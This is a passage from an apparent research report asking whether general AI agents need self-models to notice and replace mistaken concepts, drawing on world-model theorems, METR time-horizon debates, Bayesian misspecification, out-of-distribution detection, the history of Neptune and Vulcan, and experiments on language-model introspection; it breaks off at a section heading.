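The earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is about causes. It assumes that the environment consists of a fixed set of variables, each with finitely many values, connected by cause and effect. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, which doesn't affect any variable in the environment. Its utility depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. A program that reads a patient's symptoms and names the disease fits this description, because naming a disease doesn't change it.

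Something outside the system then interferes with the variables. It may set a variable to a fixed value, shift it, or reverse it, possibly only some of the time, but the change it makes to one variable can't depend on the others. Suppose the agent is told which interference has occurred and always makes the best decision. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all tasks of this kind, someone who knew only the agent's decisions and the utility could work out the causal relations and probabilities among all the variables that influence the utility. If the decisions are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to how much worse they are.

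The diagnosis example shows why. If someone heats every thermometer, a good program must stop treating a high reading as a sign of infection. It can do this reliably only if its behaviour reflects the fact that infection raises the reading and not the other way round, since a correlation between the two isn't enough.

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem is about agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities governing what happens don't change over time. The agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals in order, such as reaching one room and then another, and some goals let it choose between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.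 The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, we extract the probability by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. We tell the robot to press either a red button or a green one, then push the door a hundred times. If it presses red, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times, and if it presses green, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses green when k is 10 and red when k is 50. If we vary k, we find that the robot switches at about 30, so we can infer from its choices that the door opens on about 30% of pushes, even if the robot contains nothing that looks like a model of a door.

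For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.07. If the failure rate rises to 0.9, the bound is about 0.2, but raising n to 901 brings it back to 0.07. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes only for the next step can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

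They also tested the method on small artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise the result would also apply to a robot that knows nothing about the door and tosses a coin to choose a button. This robot succeeds half the time whatever the door does, and the best possible chance of success is at most 1, so its failure rate is never above one half.

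In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is not told which environment it is in. For example, two buildings might have corridors that look the same at one junction, but with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must remember something from earlier that tells them apart. If it always reaches the junction and its average loss is only a tenth of the loss from a wrong turn, its memories in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This comes closer to noticing that one's assumptions are wrong, but the agent only finds out which of several given environments it is in, and all of them are described by the same states.

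None of these theorems implies that a general agent needs a self-model. The 2025 theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, so it also applies to a huge table that lists the best action for every state and every stage of every goal. We could extract a world-model from the actions the table lists, but the table has no record of its predictions or errors, so it lacks even error access. Richens and colleagues claim to prove only that a world-model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

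They don't imply that the agent can revise its ontology either, since the mathematician fixes the states before the agent does anything. Suppose Cavendish and Lavoisier each had goals stated in weights and volumes, such as increasing the weight of a piece of lead. Wherever their theories predict the same results, they will choose the same actions, so the method will extract the same probabilities from both and can't tell that one believes in phlogiston and the other in oxygen. Richens and Everitt note that adding or removing variables isn't naturally an interference of the kind they study, which puts ontology change outside their theorem.

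The theorems weaken Constantin's case where she treated a world-model and causal reasoning as additional things that people would have to learn how to build. They give less support to the claim that scaling will succeed. If a general agent must contain an accurate model of its world, training one is at least as hard as learning that model, and Richens and colleagues expect that agents in complicated real environments will have to keep learning while they act.

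### Money, talent and AI systems that do research

The commenter who restated Constantin's argument in 2023 also replied to it. He expected investment in AI to grow enormously and the best researchers to work on whatever was missing, even if machine learning never produced the ability by itself.

The growth has happened. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital goods that year, 77% more than the year before. The possibility that AI systems might do some of the research themselves, which the commenter did not mention, strengthens his argument. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September Anthropic estimated in another post that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and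 development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies measured their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The share of code that a model writes measures volume, and a small part of the code may contain most of the ideas.

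A more important limitation for the argument about concepts is that these figures measure work within an existing framework. Whoever sets a well-defined task usually supplies its concepts, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. An AI system could do all such tasks perfectly without noticing that a concept was mistaken. Tests on open-ended research questions, discussed later in this report, are better evidence.

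Money also helps most when people can recognise progress. A company that wants faster code can try a thousand changes and keep those that work. If it wants an agent that replaces mistaken concepts, it first needs a test that distinguishes this from skilful use of familiar concepts, and Benson-Tilsen and Demski could not agree on which results would count. The investment argument is a good reason to expect people to try many more ideas quickly, but a weaker reason to expect the ability by any particular date, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing.

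### A conceded bet about long tasks

One prominent sceptic, Cole Wyeth, has already changed his mind. Wyeth, who worked on the reflective oracles described earlier, criticised forecasts of very fast progress in a 2025 post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and many people extrapolated this trend.

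Wyeth expected progress to stall between 4 and 16 hours because he thought longer tasks would require a model to develop a sophisticated understanding of a problem as it worked. He made a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, about whether AI would reach a horizon of eight hours by 2027. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's measure. Wyeth conceded when the score came out. For a couple of months he had expected to lose, but the score still surprised him, and he now thought that very short timelines were more likely than not.

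Wyeth's concession is good evidence against the view that language models were about to stop improving, though he said this score was not the main reason he changed his mind. The score's relevance to concepts depends on whether he was right that eight-hour tasks require a model to build a new understanding. Before the result, someone who expected him to lose suggested that a model might retrieve a stored solution where a person would have to work one out. If so, Opus 4.6 could pass the eight-hour mark without creating any concepts, and nobody knew at what task length retrieval would stop working.

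A task can be long without being conceptually difficult. Moving a large program to a new programming language may take a person days, even if every step is familiar. Seeing that two quantities called "weight" are in fact weight and density may take a minute. The first task is far harder as measured by the time horizon. One of the measure's main authors at METR (2026) warned in a note on its limitations that people overstate its precision and that it doesn't show how long an AI can work independently.

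Others have criticised the data. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered for most of 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could train on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* raises a different doubt, about tasks that take several weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. But if much longer projects can be divided, a model could complete one by doing many short, familiar jobs, and its high score would be little evidence of whether it could rethink the whole project.

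### Designing metacognition into the agent

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, defend a middle view about agents meant to keep improving with little human help. They argue that such agents need to monitor and change their own learning, that present systems mostly don't do this for themselves, and that developers should build agents that can. They call this ability metacognitive learning, after metacognition, psychologists' word for thinking about one's own thinking.

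Metacognitive learning has three components. *Metacognitive knowledge* is the agent's understanding of its own abilities, the demands of a task and the available ways of learning. *Metacognitive planning* is deciding what to learn next and how. *Metacognitive evaluation* is checking whether the learning is working and using the result to improve later plans. Liu and van der Schaar give the example of an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows that she has endurance but lacks agility, plans drills that start with the basics, and tracks how often her passes succeed. When practising alone stops helping, she looks for a coach.

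Present systems have some of this, but people usually supply it. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model attempt problems and then trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer. The model never assesses its own abilities or chooses what to practise, because the designers fixed the procedure in advance. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition. They expect it to fail when the agent moves to a field that the procedure doesn't suit, or when the agent outgrows the procedure, for example by producing solutions the procedure can no longer check.

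Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, directs more of its own learning. It records its skills as short programs, keeps track of what it can do, and chooses its next task accordingly. It learned more successfully this way than with a curriculum written by experts. But its method of acquiring skills is still fixed, and it does not evaluate whether a different method would be better.

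Liu and van der Schaar recommend building metacognition into agents. Designers would create the conditions for it and keep some of the responsibility, but the agent would make decisions about its own learning and could change how it made them, rather than follow another fixed routine. They also think that language-model agents already have many of the necessary ingredients. Their view falls between those of people who are waiting for a theory and people who expect scaling to be enough.

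Their evidence that the ability is necessary is fairly thin. Voyager's success in one game shows that an agent can benefit from choosing its own tasks, but a fixed procedure with enough variety might still achieve a lot. The three components also concern skills and strategies more than concepts. Law and Ogborne's student, who wrote the program about the falling apple, knew that her rule had failed, planned a change and checked the result, but she never questioned the assumption behind the rule. An agent with all three components could do the same, unless its knowledge of itself included the concepts it uses to describe its tasks and its evaluation could identify one of those concepts as the cause of a failure.

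## Does noticing a mistaken concept require a self-model?

The student with the falling apple shows that an agent can know about its errors without finding the mistaken concept that causes them. Premise 3 is the separate claim that an agent must understand and model itself to notice such a concept at all. A learner with only three hypotheses is simple enough to test this claim on.

### A learner that grows sure of a bad hypothesis

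The learner watches a coin being tossed and assumes that the chance of heads is the same on every toss and is either 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At first it considers these values equally likely. The coin then alternates between heads and tails for 20 tosses, starting with heads. Most people would see the pattern long before the end.

The learner follows Bayes's rule. It multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. With ten heads and ten tails, the probabilities are:

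chance 0.5: 0.5¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

chance 0.2 or 0.8: 0.2¹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.16¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

The starting beliefs are equal, so they cancel:

belief in 0.5 = 0.25¹⁰ / (0.25¹⁰ + 2 × 0.16¹⁰) ≈ 0.977

The learner is now about 98% sure that the coin is fair. But each toss of a fair coin has only a one-half chance of differing from the toss before it, so the probability that all 19 later tosses do so is

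(½)¹⁹ = 1/524,288

More data makes the learner more confident without improving its predictions. After 40 alternating tosses, it is more than 99.9% sure the coin is fair, and it still gives heads a chance of one half on the next toss. Letting it consider every chance of heads between 0 and 1 wouldn't help, because it would still settle close to one half. "The chance of heads" is a mistaken concept here, since no value of it predicts the coin well.

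The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him as the first to study a Bayesian learner's long-run beliefs when all its hypotheses are false. If the observations are independent, the beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar theorem for much larger sets of hypotheses, and later work covers observations that depend on one another, as the coin's do.

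Write d(θ) for how badly hypothesis θ predicts, on average, per observation, and d* for the lowest value that any hypothesis on the list achieves. After n observations, the belief in θ is roughly proportional to

(starting belief in θ) × e^(−n[d(θ) − d*])

For the alternating coin, d is about 0.69 for the fair hypothesis and 0.92 for the other two. The learner's beliefs depend only on the gap of 0.22 between them, so they would stay the same if every hypothesis predicted worse by the same amount. Bayes's rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so it can't reveal that all of them are bad.

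High confidence isn't even a sign that one hypothesis is better than another. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a learner that allows only two probabilities of heads for a coin, 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin is fair, both hypotheses are equally wrong. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. An ordinary result for 100 tosses of a fair coin, such as 55 heads and 45 tails, leaves the learner more than a million to one in favour of 0.8.

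### Checking a model without a rival

The learner could also test whether the data look like what its best hypothesis predicts, which statisticians call a model check. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that such checks are essential to good Bayesian work, although they are not a form of Bayesian updating.

To check a fitted model, one uses it to simulate many sets of data, each as large as the real one. One then picks a feature, such as the number of alternations, and counts how often the simulated data are as extreme as the real data. If the coin learner simulated runs of 20 tosses from its present beliefs, only about one run in 536,000 would alternate throughout. It could conclude that its model was wrong without considering another model.

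Gelman and Shalizi had this experience when they studied how income affects voting in the United States. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed far more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

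A learner could try to do the same thing within Bayes's rule by adding a hypothesis called "none of the above". Gelman and Shalizi reject this because the learner would need to know how probable the data are if all its other hypotheses are false. If the extra hypothesis treats all sequences of 20 tosses as equally likely, each has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, the same as for a fair coin. The alternating sequence then gives the learner no reason to prefer "none of the above" to the fair coin. The new hypothesis could gain only if it assigned extra probability to sequences with a pattern, and somebody would have to decide which patterns count.

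A model check requires only the lowest grade of self-model, error access. The learner must keep its predictions and be able to examine them, rather than use them once to adjust its beliefs. It does not need to represent "the chance of heads" as an idea of its own that might be wrong. In Gelman and Shalizi's account, the scientist makes the check, while the Bayesian learner remains certain that one of its hypotheses is true. But a programmer could build both roles into one machine with very little code.

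Choosing what to check is harder. If the learner counted heads, it would find ten in 20 tosses, the most likely result for a fair coin, and the model would pass. To discover the problem, it has to count alternations. An alternation is a relation between two tosses, but each of the learner's hypotheses describes one toss at a time. The hypotheses imply how often alternations should occur, but nothing in them suggests counting alternations. The learner therefore needs an idea from outside its hypotheses even to notice that they fail.

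A theorem in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that if a feature leaves out any detail of the data, some other processes produce the same values of that feature equally often. A check of that single feature detects those processes no more often than it raises false alarms. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) similarly notes that all tests of fit are weak against small departures from a model except in a few directions.

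A programmer can reduce the problem by supplying many checks. Even 1,000 checks, each as strict as the test for alternation, would together raise a false alarm for a fair coin at most about once in 500 runs. A file-compression program could serve as a broader check, since a record it can shorten a lot probably contains a pattern. But any such program detects only some patterns, so its designer has still chosen which surprises the learner can notice.

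### Putting every hypothesis on the list

A Bayesian can reply that the coin learner's list was simply too short. The universal prior gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, including one on which the coin alternates. Suppose a program for alternation is 30 bits longer than a program for a fair coin. The universal prior then makes it about 2³⁰, or a billion, times less likely at the start. But it predicts every toss with certainty, while the fair coin gives each toss a probability of one half, so its odds double each time. After n tosses they are

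2ⁿ / 2³⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻³⁰

The two hypotheses are equally likely after 30 tosses, and after 40 the odds favour alternation by about a thousand to one. The learner has changed its ontology by ordinary updating, without a model check or a self-model of any grade. In principle, this is enough to refute premise 3.

The universal prior also gives every computable theory some probability from the start. If scientists used Bayes's rule to choose between rival frameworks, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested, they would have to have given relativity some probability before anyone had thought of it, because Bayes's rule can never raise a probability of zero. Gelman and Shalizi rightly find this absurd for scientists, and call it "a truly remarkable form of Platonism".

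However, no computer can calculate the universal prior. The learner would have to know which programs produce the tosses it has seen. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. The learner can run more programs for longer, but a program that has printed nothing for a year might still print the right sequence tomorrow, so the learner can't tell how far its estimate is from the correct value.

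The universal prior also leaves out the learner, because none of the prior's hypotheses can compute the learner's forecasts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this problem remains when the learner predicts the whole universe, including itself, instead of treating itself as separate. Reflective oracles solve the problem only in theory.

An approximation that a computer can run might consider only programs below a certain length and stop each after a certain time. The list of programs is then finite, and the learner may again be misspecified. There are more than 10³⁰ possible programs of just 100 bits, so a real machine would have to leave out nearly all of them.

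A better way of choosing programs would help, but no computable learner can avoid the problem entirely. For any such learner, there is a program that runs a copy of it and outputs whichever result the learner considers less likely. This program is only slightly longer than the learner and produces a definite sequence. The true universal prior would learn to predict that sequence, but the computable learner never does better than chance. A record of its errors would reveal the failure, since it might be wrong on every toss. If it then began to reverse its predictions, it would become a different learner, and another program could defeat it in the same way. So access to its errors can help a real learner, even though an ideal one would not need it.

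### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism handles misspecification by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and a pseudonymous co-author, Diffractor, introduced it on LessWrong in 2020. It builds on the older idea of a credal set, a set of probability distributions that an agent uses in place of a single one. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across all the distributions in the set is best.

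*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with two urns. People know that half the balls in urn I are red, but not what proportion are red in urn II. Many would rather bet on urn I, even though symmetry suggests a 50% chance of red for urn II as well. A credal set can represent the difference. If the chance of red in urn II may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a ticket that pays $100 for red is worth $30 in the worst case, compared with $50 for urn I.

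Suppose someone who knows the coin's pattern offers the coin learner a bet that costs 40 cents and pays a dollar for heads, but offers it only when tails is next. The learner thinks the bet is worth 50 cents, so it accepts ten times and loses $4. An agent whose hypothesis doesn't constrain the order of tosses allows for either result on the next toss. It judges the bet by the worst case, in which the bet pays nothing, so it refuses. It would also refuse when heads was certain, so it avoids the loss but can't make a profit. To profit, it needs a hypothesis such as "each toss differs from the last", which can leave the rest of the world unspecified.

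Such partial hypotheses suit an agent too small to model its whole world, because one of them can be true even if the agent can't describe the rest of that world. The agent still has to learn which of them to use. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this in problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and has to learn the credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage in the worst case, which these agents are designed for.

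Infra-Bayesianism makes misspecification less likely and less harmful, and it doesn't require a self-model. But if none of the agent's hypotheses is about the order of tosses, being cautious will not lead it to consider that the tosses might alternate. And if all its partial hypotheses are false, it will again need some check to discover that.

### Limits on recognising the unfamiliar

The coin learner sees whether its predictions were right. An agent would often do better with an earlier warning, after it meets something its concepts don't fit but before it acts. Machine-learning researchers study a version of this problem called out-of-distribution detection, in which a detector learns from familiar examples and must then decide whether each new input comes from the same source.

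In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended a 2022 conference paper on when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call the task learnable if a single method, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best detector available to it in every situation under consideration. The task is not learnable if any familiar and unfamiliar inputs are allowed, partly because the two may overlap. For example, if a known and an unknown mineral can have the same density, colour and hardness, no detector that uses only these properties can always separate them.

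Fang and colleagues prove that a large class of detectors with limited flexibility cannot learn to detect unfamiliar cases, even if familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that removing the limit on flexibility doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a detector has measured the densities of 1,000 samples of a familiar mineral. An unfamiliar mineral's densities might all fall in the small gaps between these measurements, and the samples don't rule this out.

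Both papers also give conditions under which detection is possible. For example, Garov and Chaudhuri assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than a certain distance apart. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a known example and reject everything else, and it makes fewer errors as it sees more examples. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often have properties like this. So an agent can have a useful warning system, but only by assuming something about what unfamiliar things are like.

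Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found a more specific problem with detectors that use an ordinary image classifier. Many flag an image when the classifier is unsure which label fits. But being unsure whether something is a cat or a dog is different from doubting that it is either. A classifier that has learned only what separates cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the relevant features. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, methods based on uncertainty accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models.

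Other methods measure how far an image's features are from those of familiar images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether one of these methods could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The method scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Telling aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them. This is a small example of how an agent can miss a failure in its ontology because it describes new things only by the properties that mattered for the old ones.

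Several obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Li and colleagues trained another classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It put bottles and cans in the extra category but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Measuring the classifier's uncertainty about its parameters became less useful with more data from familiar categories, because that uncertainty shrank, much as the coin learner's uncertainty about the fair coin did. Larger models did better, but on a difficult set of images, even the largest they tested had more than 5% error that no method using its features could remove.

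An agent that keeps learning has a further problem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that update their criteria for what is familiar using inputs that aren't labeled as familiar or new. Such a detector can receive the same data whether familiar things have gradually changed or something new has arrived. Without an assumption that distinguishes the two cases, it can't guarantee both few false alarms in the first and full detection in the second.

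Understanding itself better wouldn't remove any of these limits, because the agent is missing information about the world. It can get that information by acting on the world. For example, a chemist who isn't sure whether two samples are the same mineral can put both in acid and see whether they react alike.

But an agent's actions can also hide its mistakes. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) models an agent that knows its model may be wrong and switches to a rival when the rival fits past results sufficiently better. Ba proves that the agent can keep some wrong models even when the rival is the true one. For example, an investor who is extremely pessimistic about shares stays out of the market, so she never gets the results that would show her mistake, while an extremely optimistic investor buys shares and gradually learns the truth. The pessimist correctly predicts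 what she does observe, so checking her past predictions won't reveal the mistake. She would have to realise that her pessimism determines which results she sees, which requires representing it as a view she holds and could give up.

### Neptune, Vulcan and the choice of what to change

An agent that notices a failure still has to find the cause. By the early 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated with Newton's law of gravity. Some wondered whether the law held so far from the Sun. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where that planet should be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position.

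Le Verrier later found a similar problem with Mercury. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. But it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The modern figure for the difference is 43 arcseconds per century, which would add up to one full turn in about three million years.

In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that one or more unknown bodies were orbiting closer to the Sun than Mercury. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted it as a new planet, soon known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but nobody confirmed that it existed.

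Others suspected the law of gravity itself. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. This gave the right result for Mercury, but it would have made the Moon's orbit turn about 140 arcseconds further each century, and better calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out. In 1915, Albert Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity without adjusting any number to fit Mercury. His theory replaced the concept of a gravitational force between bodies with that of curved space and time.

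Astronomers therefore tried to correct a belief about which planets exist, then the form of a law, before someone replaced the concept. They couldn't tell from the size of the error which of these to change. Both orbits differed from the predictions by small but definite amounts, and proposing an unseen planet worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and Willard Quine explained the general problem. A theory yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as which bodies exist and how instruments work, so people can always blame a failure on one of those. Gelman and Shalizi point out that scientists can often test the assumptions separately, as astronomers did when they searched for Neptune and Vulcan.

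Gelman and Shalizi also cite Mercury's orbit as one of several problems that made it clear, before relativity, that physics would have to change. This is easier to see in retrospect. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger attributed the discrepancy to dust near the Sun, and many astronomers found his explanation acceptable.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that this kind of patience is normal. In his account, scientists usually work within a shared framework, or paradigm, and treat failures as anomalies that someone will eventually explain. They start looking for a new framework only when the anomalies become serious enough. Kuhn compared the change to seeing an ambiguous drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit, and he doubted that rules of method could govern it. Such patience can be sensible, since an astronomer who abandoned Newton's theory when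 it first failed to predict the orbit of Uranus would have missed Neptune.

Gelman and Shalizi compare Kuhn's normal science to updating within a model, and the discovery of anomalies to a model check. They add that historians have found it hard to confirm the sharp breaks Kuhn described, and that similar changes happen on every scale. For example, a statistician advising on a practical problem may completely rethink it several times in a couple of hours. If Gelman and Shalizi are right, conceptual change is common in skilled work. This supports the claim that a general AI will need it, but also suggests that it can happen in small steps.

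The astronomers needed only modest self-knowledge to notice the anomalies. They could compare tables of predictions with tables of observations, which is error access. Le Verrier could do this for both planets without doubting the concept of gravitational force. Hall treated the law of gravitation as possibly wrong, but he too kept the concept. Einstein treated the concepts of space, time and gravity as human ideas that might not fit the world, which is concept access.

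Einstein was mainly trying to reconcile gravity with his earlier theory of relativity, and he used Mercury's orbit as a test, so the anomaly alone did not lead him to his new theory. He later said that reading David Hume and Ernst Mach had helped him question absolute time when he was working on the earlier theory. Both philosophers had written about how ideas arise from experience, so a partial theory of concepts seems to have helped him. But he did not have a full account of how his own mind formed concepts, and Mercury's orbit would have supported the new theory equally well if someone had reached it another way.

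### What noticing, diagnosing and replacing each require

An agent can notice a mistaken concept with error access alone if it makes the right check and its actions let the failure appear. This was true of both the coin learner and Le Verrier. The pessimistic investor shows that an agent sometimes needs concept access as well, because it has to see that its own view is keeping it from the evidence. Even so, someone else could give it the missing results, or it could discover them by sometimes acting at random.

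Diagnosing a mistaken concept requires more than noticing an error. To conclude that a concept is at fault, and not the telescope or an undiscovered planet, an agent must be able to consider that the concept could be wrong, which is concept access almost by definition. It doesn't need a theory of how the mind forms concepts, although such a theory could help it decide which ideas to suspect first.

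An agent can replace a mistaken concept without diagnosing it. Gelman and Shalizi mention a learner that picks a model at random, keeps it until its errors become too large, and then picks another at random. They say this can sometimes work surprisingly well. Such a learner has only error access, but it will eventually discard "the chance of heads" if its models include alternation. Natural selection requires even less, since the organisms that change need no record of their failures.

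The difficulty is the time this takes. Suppose an agent's model has ten parts with ten possible settings each. If one part is wrong, an agent that doesn't know which one can still fix it within 90 attempts by changing one part at a time. If three parts are wrong and the model improves only when all three are right, there are 120 possible groups of three and 729 ways to change each group, so the agent may need as many as 87,480 attempts. An agent that could tell which three parts were wrong would need at most 729.

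A model with a thousand parts has about 166 million groups of three, so a correct diagnosis would shorten the search by that factor. Replacing phlogiston was closer to this case, because chemists had to change many relations together before the new theory worked better than the old one. An agent with only error access could make such a change in principle, but perhaps not in any useful amount of time.

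Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that an agent must understand itself to notice or replace a mistaken concept. It is plausible as the weaker claim that an agent with limited time needs concept access to replace concepts closely connected to many others. How much access it needs depends on how well it can guess a good replacement without knowing what went wrong, and only experiments with actual learners can measure that.

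## Do trained models have a self-model they can use?

An agent with limited time needs concept access to replace a concept that many other concepts depend on, so it matters whether current models have it. Language models readily talk about themselves, but what they say may come straight from their training text. A model can correctly call itself a neural network without examining its internal state. Introspection here means a model's report about its own internal state that is accurate because that state caused the report.

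Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, judged that a model's account of how it had produced a piece of creative writing was not introspection. But they accepted a minimal case of introspection when a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), critics replied that introspection requires access an outsider lacks, not merely a causal link between the model's internal state and its report. If anyone who read the model's output could infer the temperature equally well, the model's inference would not meet this requirement. Several experiments therefore compare a model with an outsider.

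### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the second character of the answer they would give to a prompt. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" would have to say "u" without writing "Fuji" first. They then gave the model the unfinished sentence in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction matched.

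At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of prompts not used in the fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved from 32.6% correct to 49.4%.

They also trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o reached only 31.8% after training on the same number of examples of Llama's answers. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability doesn't explain the result.

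In another test, they changed the self-predicting GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new practice in predicting itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by silently working out its answer and then computing the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

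*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) found no evidence that language models consult their own knowledge of grammar when asked about it. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure what it has learned about grammar without asking it. They can then ask it whether a sentence is grammatical and compare its answers with those probabilities. If the model uses its own knowledge to answer, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they did not.

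Song and colleagues attribute the apparent advantage to similarity, because models with similar designs and training data tend to give similar answers, and a model is most similar to itself. This could also explain the test with Claude's answers, since the retrained GPT-4o resembled its new self more than its old one. But Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues asked whether the ability appears without such training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents tests in which leading models did seem to have privileged access to their own behaviour without explicit training for it, although the ability did not transfer easily between tasks.

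Predicting one's own answers is only part of error access. A log of forecasts and results is also more reliable than a model that predicts itself correctly half the time. Binder and colleagues admit that anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can have private information about itself more strongly than the claim that this information is useful.

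### Describing a tendency nobody named

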